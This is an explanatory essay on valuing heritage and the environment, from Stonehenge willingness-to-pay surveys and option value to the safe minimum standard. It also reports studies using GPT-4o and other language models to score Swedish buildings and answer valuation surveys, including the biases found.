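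In an earlier study, from 1998, a narrow majority of respondents preferred the status quo to a tunnel. The study came about because English Heritage, which runs the monument, wanted evidence that the British public cared about the surroundings of the stones, according to The Art Newspaper. The result is compatible with a positive net value. If 49 people would each pay £20 for a tunnel and 51 would each need £10 to accept it, the majority is against it, but the supporters' £980 exceeds the opponents' £510. The two surveys were also nearly twenty years apart and described different schemes. Still, a planner given only the net figure would not know that most respondents in the earlier study preferred the status quo, whether because they liked seeing the stones from the car or because they preferred what they knew.

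The transport secretary approved the scheme in November 2020 against the examiners' advice. He thought the harm to the World Heritage Site as a whole would be "less than substantial", which allowed him to weigh it against the scheme's benefits, but officials had not briefed him in detail about the effects on individual monuments (Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, *R (Save Stonehenge WHS Ltd) v Transport Secretary*, 2022). The High Court quashed the consent in July 2021 (Local Government Lawyer, *Stonehenge conservation group fails in Court of Appeal bid for judicial review*). The government granted consent again in July 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld it in October 2024 (Landmark Chambers, *A303 Stonehenge DCO*).

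By then a new government had withdrawn the funding. The Department for Transport's *Revocation of the A303 Amesbury to Berwick Down Development Consent Order 2023* (2026) announced on 17 March 2026 that the minister would revoke the consent, and the order took effect the next day, according to the Stonehenge Alliance (2026). Anyone who revives the scheme will have to apply for permission again. Of the 236 people and bodies who responded to the proposal to revoke, 181 were in favour, many because they feared irreversible harm to the site. The minister's own reasons were lack of money, changed transport priorities and uncertainty for landowners along the route. The £955 million was an estimate of what the public would be willing to pay, and no one ever collected it.

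### Whether people would pay more for more

Economists had argued about such surveys long before the Stonehenge one, most fiercely after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. A contingent valuation study for the state of Alaska found that the median American household would pay about $31 to prevent another such spill, or $2.8 billion nationwide. Most of those households would never see the Alaskan coast, so this was almost entirely non-use value. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such figures were reliable enough to use in assessing damages.

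The NOAA panel reported in 1993 that a careful survey could give a court a starting point for assessing damages. It recommended interviewing people in person and asking them to vote yes or no on a payment. Interviewers should remind people what else they could spend the money on and which similar places were undamaged. The panel also wanted a scope test, which checks whether people will pay more to prevent greater harm.

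A well-known study by William Desvousges and colleagues had failed such a test. Separate groups stated what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Critics concluded that people were paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, or "warm glow", and weren't putting a value on each bird. Defenders replied that the survey had also described the birds as a share of the population, which was tiny in all three cases, at most about 2 per cent. Richard Carson, who led the Alaskan study, later reviewed many other scope tests and found that in most of them people would pay more for more of a good. People may also reasonably care less about each additional bird, so ten times as many birds need not be worth ten times as much.

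The British evidence on heritage is less reassuring. The consultancy Alma Economics ran four experiments for DCMS with more than 13,000 adults. One tested three changes at the Natural History Museum in London: a reduction in what the museum covers, cuts to its community services, and a difference in how long it would be maintained. In each case, people were willing to pay something, but doubling the size of the change had no statistically significant effect on the amount. An effect is still possible, but a planner should not use such answers to price one gallery or one year of maintenance. DCMS suggests that respondents struggled to separate part of the museum from the whole, and recommends trying choice experiments, in which people choose between packages that differ in several features.

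Insensitivity to scope can mislead a planner when it adds up separate surveys. Suppose twenty towns each ask the same national sample how much their household would pay to save the town's market hall, and the average answer is £12 each time. A planner that adds the results will conclude that the average household would pay £240 to save all twenty. If a single survey about all twenty halls had produced an average of £15, the planner would be overstating their value sixteenfold. It could avoid this by surveying people about the whole package it is considering, but a planner that searches through thousands of packages can't run a survey for each.

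### How the question changes the answer

People answering a survey do not have to pay the amount they name, so they may say they would pay more than they really would. Researchers try to reduce this hypothetical bias with a "cheap talk" script, which warns respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, or with an oath to answer truthfully. Alma Economics tested both, along with several other survey features, on people who had not visited the Natural History Museum in the past three years. Many of the questions used a payment card, a list of amounts from which people pick one.

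| Feature of the survey | Effect on stated willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the cheap talk script | 30% higher |
| Leaving out the oath | No significant effect |
| Listing the largest amounts first on the card | 36% higher than with the smallest first |
| Adding news about why the answers matter for policy | No effect on the amount, but people were more certain |
| Monthly instead of annual payments | Many times higher once added up |
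| A single payment instead of repeated ones | Lower once added up |
| A tax instead of a donation, both annual for three years | No significant difference |
| Asking about the household instead of the individual | Lower |

The ordering result is the most awkward for the method, because the order of amounts on a card has nothing to do with a museum's worth. People probably fix on the first figures they see. These effects are also large enough to decide real cases. If the Stonehenge estimate had been 30 per cent too high for such reasons, correcting it would have reduced the heritage value from £955 million to £735 million and the scheme's ratio from 1.15 to 0.96. This is only an illustration, since the experiments tested answers about museums, not roads.

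To deal with these effects, DCMS recommends the cautious option in most cases: a cheap talk script, amounts in ascending or random order, and few payments over a short period. This makes overstatement less likely and lets officials compare studies, but it doesn't show that the lowest answer is the true one. The non-visitors offered to donate an average of £11.95 a year, indefinitely, to preserve the museum. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, that is equivalent to £341 now. A planner that converted the annual figure in this way would be using a sum that few respondents can have had in mind.

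Another method, wellbeing valuation, avoids asking about money. It looks for a link between an event and people's reported satisfaction with their lives, then works out how much income would have the same effect. Alma Economics tried it on the permanent closure of cultural sites that people knew about but didn't use, and found no meaningful effect. DCMS tentatively concludes that the method cannot measure non-use value reliably. The closures may not have mattered to non-users, but the method could also have missed a real loss. A loss worth £12 a year would be far too small to show up in answers to a question about life as a whole, and some people may care whether a museum survives without feeling any less satisfied when it closes.

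### Refusals and the people who count

Some respondents say they would pay nothing because they think the government should pay, or because they object to putting a price on a church. Analysts call these protest answers. They usually identify them with a follow-up question and remove them, because someone who gives a protest answer may still value the church.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 respondents give protest zeros, and the other 800 would pay £15 on average. The average is £12 with the zeros and £15 without them, so for 50,000 households, removing them raises the total from £600,000 to £750,000. Removing them also assumes that the protesters would otherwise have answered like everyone else. People who refuse to price a church because it is sacred to them may care about it more than anyone who named a sum, but neither total includes the value they place on it.

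The analyst also has to decide which households to count. If households would pay an average of £5 each for a theatre, its value is £10 million counting only the nearest 2 million households, but £140 million counting all 28 million in the country. Alma Economics studied three museums, one in London and two in Liverpool, and found that non-use value generally fell over the first 100 to 200 kilometres from the museum but could then rise again, for reasons that are unclear. DCMS advises analysts to stop counting at the distance where the initial fall levels off. This is cautious, but it gives no weight to people farther away who may care just as much.

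Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. A poor tenant who would give up a day's food for a chapel may well offer less than a rich commuter who would give up a bottle of wine. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to each pound from people on low incomes, but such weights don't solve the problem of a large group with a weak preference outweighing a small group with a strong one. If a site is sacred to 500 people who would each pay £1,000 to protect it, and 5 million others would each pay £1 for a car park there, the totals are £500,000 for protection and £5 million for the car park. The right decision depends on whether the 500 have a claim to the site or only a strong preference, and the survey doesn't measure this. Surveys also usually leave out foreign visitors, and count future generations only through the bequest values of people now living.

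### Compensation for a loss

A survey about an existing building can ask what people would pay to keep it or what they would accept for losing it. Willingness to accept (WTA) is often several times willingness to pay (WTP). Many economists once treated the gap as a sign of careless answers, because standard theory seemed to imply that the two amounts should be close unless the thing was worth a lot relative to people's incomes.

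Michael Hanemann showed in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1991) that the theory allows a large gap between WTP and WTA for public goods. The size of the gap depends on the ratio of how quickly demand for the good rises with income to how easily other goods can substitute for it. WTP and WTA are equal if the substitutes are good enough, but if there are hardly any, WTA can be infinite, while WTP can never exceed what a person has.

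Suppose, for example, that someone has an income m of 30, in thousands of pounds, and enjoys q = 30 units of heritage. If money is a perfect substitute for heritage, her utility is m + q. If it is a poor substitute, let her utility be 1/(1/m + 1/q), which depends mostly on whichever of m and q is smaller. A developer wants to remove some of the heritage.

| Heritage falls from 30 to | Perfect substitute: WTP and WTA | Poor substitute: WTP | Poor substitute: WTA |
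|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | No sum is enough |

In the first row, when money is a poor substitute for heritage, her utility starts at 15, because 1/30 + 1/30 = 1/15. With only 20 units of heritage, she needs an income of 60 to get back to 15, because 1/60 + 1/20 = 1/15, so she would accept no less than 30 in compensation. But losing the 10 units of heritage hurts her only as much as losing 10 of income would, so she would pay at most 10 to prevent it. If heritage falls to 15, no amount of money can return her to her starting utility.

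Her willingness to pay is the same in both cases, so a planner can't learn from a survey that asks only about payment whether anything could replace the building. Hanemann's result also shows that the householders in the Roskill inquiry who implied that no price would make them leave could have been perfectly consistent, although it can't show that they were sincere.

Hanemann's explanation does not cover every gap. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted about twice as much to give it up as other people would pay for one. Mugs have plenty of substitutes, and the owners had not had time to form much attachment. When Jason Shogren and colleagues (1994) later ran repeated auctions, the gap closed with practice for mugs and sweets but persisted for a health risk that had no good substitute. So a demand for high compensation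 may reflect a real lack of substitutes or mere reluctance to give up what one has. A planner that accepts every such figure will protect many things for no good reason. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask respondents what they would accept in place of the building.

The choice between the two measures also depends on who has a right to what. If people have a right to keep the building, a developer is taking something from them, and the fair measure is what they would accept for it. If they have no such right, they are asking for a benefit, and the measure is what they would pay. The widow has a right to her cottage, so the relevant figure is her £260,000, even if she could never have raised that much to buy it. For damage to a public monument, compensation is the better measure in principle, because the public already has the monument. The NOAA panel still recommended willingness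 to pay because it is more conservative: people asked about compensation have little reason to keep their figures down. A planner that follows this advice should treat the result as a lower limit on the loss, and an especially unreliable one for things with no close substitute.

The Stonehenge survey used both measures. Supporters of the tunnel stated what they would pay and opponents what they would accept, so the survey treated the existing road as the state people were entitled to. That made the test harder for the tunnel to pass. The survey could equally have started from the public's right to an undamaged prehistoric landscape, and then the claim to compensation would have belonged to people who valued the land the new road would cut through.

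### What a price cannot express

Even a perfect survey would measure only how much people value a thing, so it would miss particular value, which depends on which thing it is. If the townspeople would pay £20 each to keep their market hall and £20 each for a new concert hall, a planner relying on the survey could demolish the first to build the second and record no loss. Cohen's conservative would say that the town had lost the market hall itself. A higher valuation wouldn't solve the problem, because if people would pay £25 each to keep the market hall, the planner could still replace it with anything they valued at £26.

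A higher willingness to accept comes closer, because it rises when people find substitutes poor. But it is still a sum of money, which doesn't show why the substitutes are poor. One person might want £1,000 in compensation for losing the hall because there is no other covered market within thirty miles, and another might want the same amount because her grandparents met there. A new market nearby would make up for the loss only for the first person.

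The museum experiment may have the same problem to some degree. People who value the Natural History Museum as a single thing might offer the same amount to prevent a small cut or one twice as large, because in both cases they are paying to protect the museum. A warm glow from giving would produce the same answers, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Asking people whether they would be equally content for their money to go to a different museum might separate them.

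## The value of waiting when a loss cannot be undone

A council that keeps its market hall this year can still demolish it next year, but it can't undo a demolition. A survey of what people would pay for the hall today doesn't measure this difference, and a planner that gives each finished plan a single score ignores it. Economists have tried to account for it with two concepts, option value and quasi-option value.

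### Uncertain wants and missing knowledge

The idea of option value goes back to Weisbrod's *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964). Someone who may never visit a national park might still pay to keep the option. As with existence value, the park can't collect this money at the gate, so it may close even if it is worth keeping. Weisbrod was concerned with things that people use rarely and unpredictably, and whose supply is hard or impossible to restore once it stops. He thought public subsidy might be justified in such cases, which also included hospitals and urban transport.

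An early reply, *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, pointed out that the option to visit the park can be worth nothing to the person who holds it. If the park charged each visitor the most they would pay, nobody would gain from visiting, so nobody would pay in advance to keep the option.

Economists later narrowed option value to mean the most a person would pay now to keep a thing available, minus the average gain she expects from using it, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains. Suppose a resident has a one in ten chance of holding her wedding party in the market hall and would gain £200 if she did, so her expected gain is £20. If she would pay £23 now to keep the hall available, her option value is £3. This value comes from her dislike of risk, and it can be negative. If she would hold the party only in a year when she had money to spare, paying in advance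 might hurt her more in a bad year than the party would please her in a good one. If a survey asks people what they would pay before they know whether they will visit, their answers already include this value, so a planner should not add it again.

Quasi-option value is the expected gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known, and it doesn't depend on anyone's dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, introduced it independently. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will choose irreversible plans too often, even if they are neutral about risk. An AI planner that stores one expected value for each building will make the same mistake.

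### A building that may turn out to matter

Suppose a council can demolish an old building now, for a total benefit of 60. Keeping it yields 8 while historians study it. Their work will show that the building is worth either 100 (probability 0.4) or 10 (probability 0.6). The council can still demolish it then, for a benefit of 50. There is no discounting.

A planner that ignores the study compares three plans. Demolishing the building now yields 60. Keeping it for ever yields an average of 8 + 46 = 54. Keeping it for now and demolishing it later yields 8 + 50 = 58. The planner demolishes it now because that yields the most. A planner that counts the study takes into account that the council will keep the building if it proves valuable and demolish it otherwise. Waiting is then worth 8 + (0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 50) = 78, so this planner waits.

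For the general formula, let B₁(0) be the benefit of keeping the building in the first period. Let B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) be the later benefits of keeping it and of demolishing it, where θ stands for the unknown facts. E means the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, compare two values of keeping the building for now:

With learning: V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))]

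Without learning: V*(0) = B₁(0) + max(E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)])

The quasi-option value is V̂(0) − V*(0), which here is 78 − 58 = 20. It can't be negative, because the council can ignore anything it learns.

Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) clarified that the quasi-option value of 20 is the value of the historians' findings if the building is still there. The study is worth only 18 to the council overall, because the council would demolish and get 60 without it, but wait and get 78 with it. Fisher and Hanemann show that the quasi-option value is never smaller than this overall value. The OECD, however, defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the best immediate commitment, which is 18 here, so anyone who uses a published figure needs to check which definition it follows.

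A planner also cannot decide by comparing the quasi-option value alone with the usual cost-benefit result. A now-or-never comparison favours demolition by 60 − 54 = 6. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) shows that demolishing now is justified only if this advantage exceeds the quasi-option value plus what he calls the simple option value, the gain from being able to demolish later even if nobody learns anything. In the example, the quasi-option value is 20 and the simple option value is 58 − 54 = 4, so the advantage of 6 falls short of the required 24. If demolishing now yielded 76, its advantage of 22 would exceed the quasi-option value, but waiting would still be better, by 78 to 76.

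*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) treats the 20 as a correction for a planner that ignores learning, like a tax on demolition. With a tax of 20, demolishing yields 40, which is less than 58, so that planner waits. The 20 is not a further benefit of the building to add to its existence value. A planner that had already worked out the 78 and then added 20 would count the same gain twice. It would value waiting at 98 and wrongly refuse a demolition worth 90.

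Waiting will usually look like a mistake afterwards. In six cases out of ten, the building proves ordinary and the council demolishes it, ending up with 58 instead of 60. In the other four, the council ends up with 108. An auditor who counted bad outcomes without looking at their size would advise the council to stop waiting.

### When waiting stops paying

Small changes to the example can reverse the answer. In each row below, everything else stays the same.

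| Change | Value of waiting | Value of demolishing now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 60 |
| A developer offers more for the site today | 78 | 80 |
| The study is cancelled and nobody learns anything | 58 | 60 |
| The chance that the building is valuable is 0.03 | 59.5 | 60 |
| Even a valuable building would be worth only 45 | 58 | 60 |
| The developer leaves, so later demolition yields 15 | 57 | 60 |
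| The building needs repairs costing 20 in the meantime | 58 | 60 |

Waiting can be worthwhile even when the study is unlikely to settle the question. If the historians had only a one in five chance of settling it, waiting would still be worth 62. But in the row where the building is worth at most 45, even a perfect study would be useless, because the council would demolish the building whatever the historians found. A fixed penalty on anything a planner can't undo would still apply there, even though no finding could change the choice.

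Delay reduces the benefit of even a successful study. If the 60 is already a present value, and the council discounts later sums at 3.5 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the answer comes within about eight and a half years. The building may also decay during the study, and an owner who wants to demolish it has little reason to mend the roof. If its value in the good case falls from 100 to below 55, the council would have done better to demolish at the start.

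Krutilla argued that people could always develop a preserved landscape later, as Resources' *Considering John Krutilla and the Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* recounts. Whether they can depends on the law as well as the land. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* observes that governments rarely repeal regulations. If the council lists the building and can never remove the listing, it has to keep the building even if it proves to be worth only 10. Keeping it for ever yields 54, the worst result of the three plans. The example therefore supports temporary protection with a review date, but it counts against permanent protection.

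Refusing to build can also cause irreversible losses. A child who spends three years in an overcrowded flat because the council postponed new housing doesn't get those years back. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* recommends treating reversibility as a matter of degree, and notes that delay can shrink a project's benefits or miss the opportunity entirely. A planner that counts demolition as irreversible but ignores the harm of delay will favour old buildings for no good reason.

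Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger when people can learn only by going ahead, as when they drill exploratory wells to see whether there is oil under the sea. They think most environmental cases are different, because biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. Heritage includes both kinds. A historian can read a building's deeds while it stands, but an archaeologist may have to dig up a site to find out what is in it. Even then, the need to learn justifies digging only as much of the site as it takes to answer the question, which may be a single trench.

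Once the study is over, the quasi-option value is zero. If the building proves to be worth 10, the argument for waiting no longer supports keeping it. Anyone who still wants to keep it needs a different reason, such as Cohen's or the attachment of the people who use it. Someone could always commission another study, but a planner can avoid waiting for ever by recording what it expects to learn, by when, and which finding would change its choice.

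### Estimates from real cases

Fisher and Hanemann used a partly hypothetical case to show how large the effect might be. In the 1970s, researchers found a wild perennial relative of maize in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders hoped to use it to develop a crop that farmers would not have to replant every year. Fisher and Hanemann imagined deciding whether to develop the land before anyone knew if this would work. They assumed a one in four chance of any benefit from preserving the plant's habitat. The average future benefit was $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, so a planner working with averages would see little reason to wait. Yet the quasi-option value was $328 million, which meant development was worth starting only if its immediate benefit exceeded that of preservation by more than this amount. The figure depends heavily on the assumed probabilities,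 but the case shows that a place can be worth preserving for a while even when preservation will probably turn out to be the less valuable use of the land. A council deciding whether to discard an uncatalogued archive is in a similar position.

Few studies have measured the value of waiting, and their results are mixed. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest. But the quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In Sardinia, residents were willing to pay extra for cautious plans for a wetland when told that researchers could learn more about its scientific and cultural value. At Clear Lake in Iowa, 158 people answered questions about paying for cleaner water now or deciding a year later with more information. They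 valued not committing yet at more than three-quarters of what they would pay on average for the improvement. The sample was small, but the result illustrates that the same reasoning can favor delaying an expensive restoration as well as a demolition.

### Benefits that grow and benefits that shrink

Today's figures can also mislead when nobody expects to learn anything, because some values change predictably. Krutilla had argued that technology would make canyons more valuable relative to dams. With Anthony Fisher and Charles Cicchetti, he turned this argument into a calculation about the proposed High Mountain Sheep dam in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States.

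The yearly benefit of a hydroelectric dam is the money it saves compared with the cheapest other source of power. A dam keeps the technology it was built with, while utilities replace their other power stations with better ones. *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) reports that the cost of power from these other stations had been falling by about 4.5 per cent a year for two decades. The advantage of a dam in Hells Canyon would therefore shrink, while the value of the undammed canyon would rise as more people with more money wanted to visit it.

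Let P be the starting annual benefit of preservation, which grows at a rate α, and D the starting annual benefit of development, which technology erodes at a rate r. With a discount rate of i, the present values are

Preservation: Σ P(1 + α)ᵗ / (1 + i)ᵗ

Development: Σ D / [(1 + r)ᵗ(1 + i)ᵗ]

where Σ means adding up the results for every year t. Growth offsets discounting, and technical progress adds to it. With i at 9 per cent, α at 5 per cent and r at 4 per cent, each £1 of starting benefit, continued for ever, is worth £26.25 for preservation but only £7.49 for development. A preserved site would then need to start with only 29 per cent of the benefit of its replacement.

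For Hells Canyon, the economists assumed growth would slow as the canyon filled with visitors. They calculated how large the canyon's benefits would have to be in the first year to match the dam, and compared the result with estimates for fishing and hunting, without trying to value everything the canyon offered. These are their published figures at a discount rate of 9 per cent.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
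| Present value of the dam, allowing for cheaper power elsewhere | $13,809,000 |
| Present value of each $1 of first-year benefit from the canyon | $172.35 |
| First-year benefit the canyon needed to match the dam | $80,122 |
| First-year benefit of the canyon, as estimated | $895,000 |
| Annual benefit of the dam by the conventional method | $2,900,000 |

A conventional analyst would have compared the canyon's preservation benefit of $895,000 a year with $2.9 million and chosen the dam. With changes over time included, that benefit was 11 times the amount needed to justify preservation. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, tried 27 combinations of assumptions, and the benefit needed never rose above $147,422.

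Allowing for better technology cut the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 10 per cent, but it cut the net benefit by about half because the dam was only slightly cheaper than its rivals. (If power worth 100 costs 90 to produce, losing 5 of the 100 halves the profit.) Even then, the canyon's benefits had to grow for preservation to be worth more than the dam. At a constant $895,000 a year, discounted at 9 per cent, they were worth $9.9 million, less than the dam's $13.8 million. Steady growth of about 2.4 per cent a year would have been enough to close the gap.

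The estimate of $895,000 was rough because the economists had no proper study of demand. They assigned a value to each day's visit, such as $5 for fishing and $25 for hunting big game. Nearly a third of the total was lost enjoyment for hunters who would keep coming after the dam was built. Without that item, the total would still have been more than seven times the benefit needed to justify preservation. The economists also left out some losses of fish and the option value of rare geology and wildlife, which would have favoured preservation. Their forecast of ever cheaper power soon looked doubtful, since oil prices rose steeply in 1973. But assuming no technical progress at all would only have doubled the benefit needed, to about $160,000. Congress protected the canyon in 1975, and nobody built the dam.

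In this model, waiting has no value as a way to learn. The dam becomes a worse choice every year compared with the canyon, so Fisher and colleagues conclude that the developer should build it "immediately, if at all". They add that planners can reconsider if something unexpected happens, such as a lasting rise in energy costs. They also prove more generally that, when values go up and down, it can be right to refuse a development that is worthwhile at present if people would soon want to reverse it and couldn't. A council whose market hall stands half empty in a recession should therefore consider the years after the recession before it sells the site.

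A planner can't assume that everything old will grow in value. Smith (1975), in *Relative Prices, Technical Change, and Environmental Preservation*, examined when this assumption holds. Demand has to rise strongly with income, close substitutes have to be scarce, and more of the thing must be hard to produce. An ancient cathedral may meet all three conditions. A Victorian market hall that is one of twenty similar halls has many close substitutes, and a chapel whose congregation is dying out may lose value every year unless other people take an interest in it. The planner therefore has to estimate the growth rate from evidence about the particular place or type of place.

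Growth in the annual benefit matters most over long periods. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, £1,000 of benefit a hundred years from now is worth £32 today. If the annual benefit is £1,000 now and grows by 2 per cent a year, the benefit in the hundredth year is worth £232 today. Growth of 2 per cent has the same effect as cutting the discount rate to about 1.5 per cent. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) similarly finds that, under certain conditions, such values are equivalent to a lower discount rate on future benefits. A planner can either include the growth in its estimates of future benefits or lower the discount rate, but if it does both for the same reason, it counts the growth twice.

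### The safe minimum standard

All these calculations need probabilities or growth rates, and sometimes nobody can supply them. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a simpler rule, the safe minimum standard of conservation, in a 1952 book that Vaughn calls his major work (*Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*, 1997). *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems* (Margolis and Nævdal) describes the standard as a floor below which society should not let key ecosystem services fall. Bishop applied the idea to extinction, which he thought society should avoid unless the social costs of doing so are "unacceptably large" (*Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, 1978).

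A planner that follows this rule needs to estimate only the cost of saving a species or a building, which is usually easier than estimating what it is worth. The rule also shifts the burden of proof onto the people who want to destroy something.

The obvious objection is that the rule's outcome depends on the word "unacceptably", and the rule gives no basis for choosing a limit. The Roskill Commission estimated that sparing Cublington and Stewkley's Norman church would cost an extra £100 million. A planner following the rule would have built the runways at Cublington if its limit were £50 million, and at Foulness if it were £150 million. Bishop regarded the limit as a question of fairness between generations, since people today bear the cost and later generations get much of the benefit. That explains why economists can't set the limit alone, but it doesn't produce a figure. A council could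 at least fix its limit before it knows which buildings are at stake, so that nobody can adjust it to suit a favoured project. It would also need a limit on total cost, because costs that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable total.

Economists once hoped to derive the rule from game theory, by treating nature as an opponent and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Ready and Bishop, in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, found that this doesn't work, because two equally plausible versions of the game give opposite answers. Suppose a town archive costs 10 to keep and may contain deeds that would save the town from losing 100 in a lawsuit. The town could lose 100 by throwing the archive away but at most 10 by keeping it, so it should keep it. Now suppose the archive may instead contain a manuscript that the town could sell for 100. Keeping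 the archive could still lose the town 10, while throwing it away can't leave the town worse off than it is today. By the same reasoning, the town should now throw the archive away, though the possible benefit of keeping it is 100 in both cases.

The rule is also harder to apply to heritage than to wildlife. A species can survive the death of one animal, but the loss of any individual building is irreversible, so a ban on irreversible losses would protect even garden sheds. A planner would have to apply the standard to types of building, or to buildings that Matthes would call irreplaceable because nothing else is valuable in the same way. If a region had twenty similar market halls and the floor was set at five, the planner could weigh the first fifteen losses in the ordinary way and apply the standard only to the last five. The planner would first have to find out which halls really are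 alike.

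## AI systems as estimators of heritage value

A planner can't apply a rule that protects the last five market halls in a region without data on where the halls are. Surveys are too slow to fill every such gap, but AI systems can produce estimates quickly and cheaply. Researchers have used models to judge buildings from photographs and to answer valuation questions, and they have built algorithms that infer what people value from what they have kept.

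### Scoring buildings from photographs

Sweden has no complete register of buildings with heritage value. This became a problem when an EU directive on energy performance required each member state to plan the renovation of its whole building stock, because heritage buildings may need exemptions or gentler measures. Energy certificates could not replace the missing register. RISE's *Can AI be used to future proof built cultural heritage* quotes a researcher at the Swedish National Heritage Board who says that the certificates often record cultural value by mistake.

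The board turned to GPT-4o, which can interpret pictures as well as text. Johansson, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *Using street view images and visual LLMs to predict heritage values*, sent the model about 281,000 Google Street View pictures, with a prompt that drew on the checklists Swedish authorities use in building surveys. The model filled in a form about each building's age, materials and windows, and gave a heritage score from 1 to 100. An earlier prompt, which asked only whether the heritage value was high or low, had produced inconsistent answers. After dropping buildings that were hard to see, the team had scores for 154,710 energy certificates, using the highest score when a certificate covered several buildings.

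The board already treated a building as heritage if it had national or local legal protection or dated from before 1920. It added buildings that scored 50 or more, which together had 5 million square metres of heated floor area, about 1 per cent of the total. It had chosen the cut-off to add roughly that much. The choice mattered a great deal because the model gave mostly round scores, and 77 per cent of the added floor area scored exactly 50. A cut-off of 60 would have added only 1.2 million square metres, and a cut-off of 40 about 14 million.

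Heritage experts then checked fifty buildings, ten in each of five towns, and found that all of them had features people now associate with heritage value. This is good evidence that buildings at the cut-off have such features. But the experts looked mainly at buildings with a score of 50, so the check shows little about what the model missed. The mapping tool they used also displayed each building's score next to its picture, which may have influenced their judgments.

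The official registers show more clearly what the model misses. Among buildings with a usable picture, 74 per cent of the nationally protected floor area scored 50 or more, against only 36 per cent of the locally protected floor area. Johansson and colleagues suggest that municipalities often protect modest, everyday or modern buildings, whereas national listings favour ornament and visible age, which the model also scores highly. Wooden buildings scored low too. Among certificates for buildings from before 1900, 25 per cent of those with wooden façades scored 50 or more, against 53 per cent for plaster, 69 per cent for brick and 80 per cent for stone, so age does not explain the low scores. The traditional timber constructions that did score highly are ones whose heritage value experts have written about at length, so the model may be repeating experts' published praise.

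### How much of the pattern is bias

In Stockholm, 16.9 per cent of certificates scored 50 or more, compared with 4.7 per cent in the rest of the country. Stockholm also has more old buildings, so the fair comparison is between buildings of similar age. (The Swedish records give 1929 as a default year for many buildings from 1929 or earlier.)

| Construction period | Stockholm, share scoring 50 or more | Elsewhere, share scoring 50 or more |
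|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | 69% | 42% |
| 1900–1919 | 65% | 36% |
| 1929 | 41% | 25% |
| 1920–1944, except 1929 | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| 1945–1959 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1960 or later | 0.9% | 0.5% |

If Stockholm's buildings had reached a score of 50 as often as buildings of the same age elsewhere, 10.1 per cent would have done so. Age therefore explains about 44 per cent of the gap. Bias or real differences between the buildings could explain the rest. Many building styles appeared in Stockholm first, the "before 1900" category covers several centuries, and the capital may have fewer wooden façades.

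The share also rose steeply with local income, from 3.2 per cent in areas where the average disposable income was below 300,000 kronor a year to about 40 per cent where it was above 500,000. Again, age explains only part of this, since among buildings from 1920 to 1944 (leaving out 1929) the share rose from 4.3 per cent in the poorest areas to 31.6 per cent in the richest. Johansson and colleagues conclude that the model reproduces bias, though they acknowledge that richer people tend to live in buildings with high heritage value. A fair judge might also give higher scores to grander and better-kept façades. To separate the two explanations, experts would have to rate a random sample of buildings from rich and poor areas without seeing the model's score or the address.

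Whatever its cause, the pattern affected the board's list less than these figures suggest. The largest differences between Stockholm and elsewhere are in the first three rows of the table, which cover buildings the board had already counted because of their age. Among the later buildings, 2.8 per cent reached the cut-off in Stockholm and 1.2 per cent elsewhere. That comes to 340 certificates in Stockholm, about 100 more than the rates elsewhere would have produced.

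A harder problem for this method is that a photograph shows only the present. An exact replica of a Norman church would score as highly as the original, and the bar where Matthes's softball team used to drink would score nothing. Johansson and colleagues stress that the façade is a small part of a full assessment, which also covers the building's history and use. A model may have learned some of that history in training. GPT-4o recognised the Turning Torso, a much-discussed skyscraper in Malmö, and correctly gave its height as 54 storeys. But it also dated the buildings on 812 certificates to about a thousand years ago, when only six certificates gave dates that old. If models have learned the history of famous buildings but guess at the rest, their scores will favour places that are already famous.

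The board used the scores only to analyse the building stock as a whole, where missing some buildings matters less. It sent each of Sweden's 290 municipalities information about its own stock, including the group that the model had added, and it plans to tell users that they must verify any heritage features. An AI planner that used the scores to choose which building to demolish would be applying them to individual buildings, which the board avoided.

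### Asking a language model what something is worth

Language models can also answer contingent valuation questions themselves, so a planner could in principle ask one about every plan it considers. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, tested how far such answers can be trusted by giving six models a published survey about water quality in three American river basins. Each question described a clean-up and an annual tax, from $20 to $3,000, that a household would pay for five years. The model had to advise a family of four how to vote. The questions covered every combination of three kinds of clean-up, three areas, ten taxes and three incomes, each repeated ten times, so the six models cast 16,200 votes, 2,700 each.

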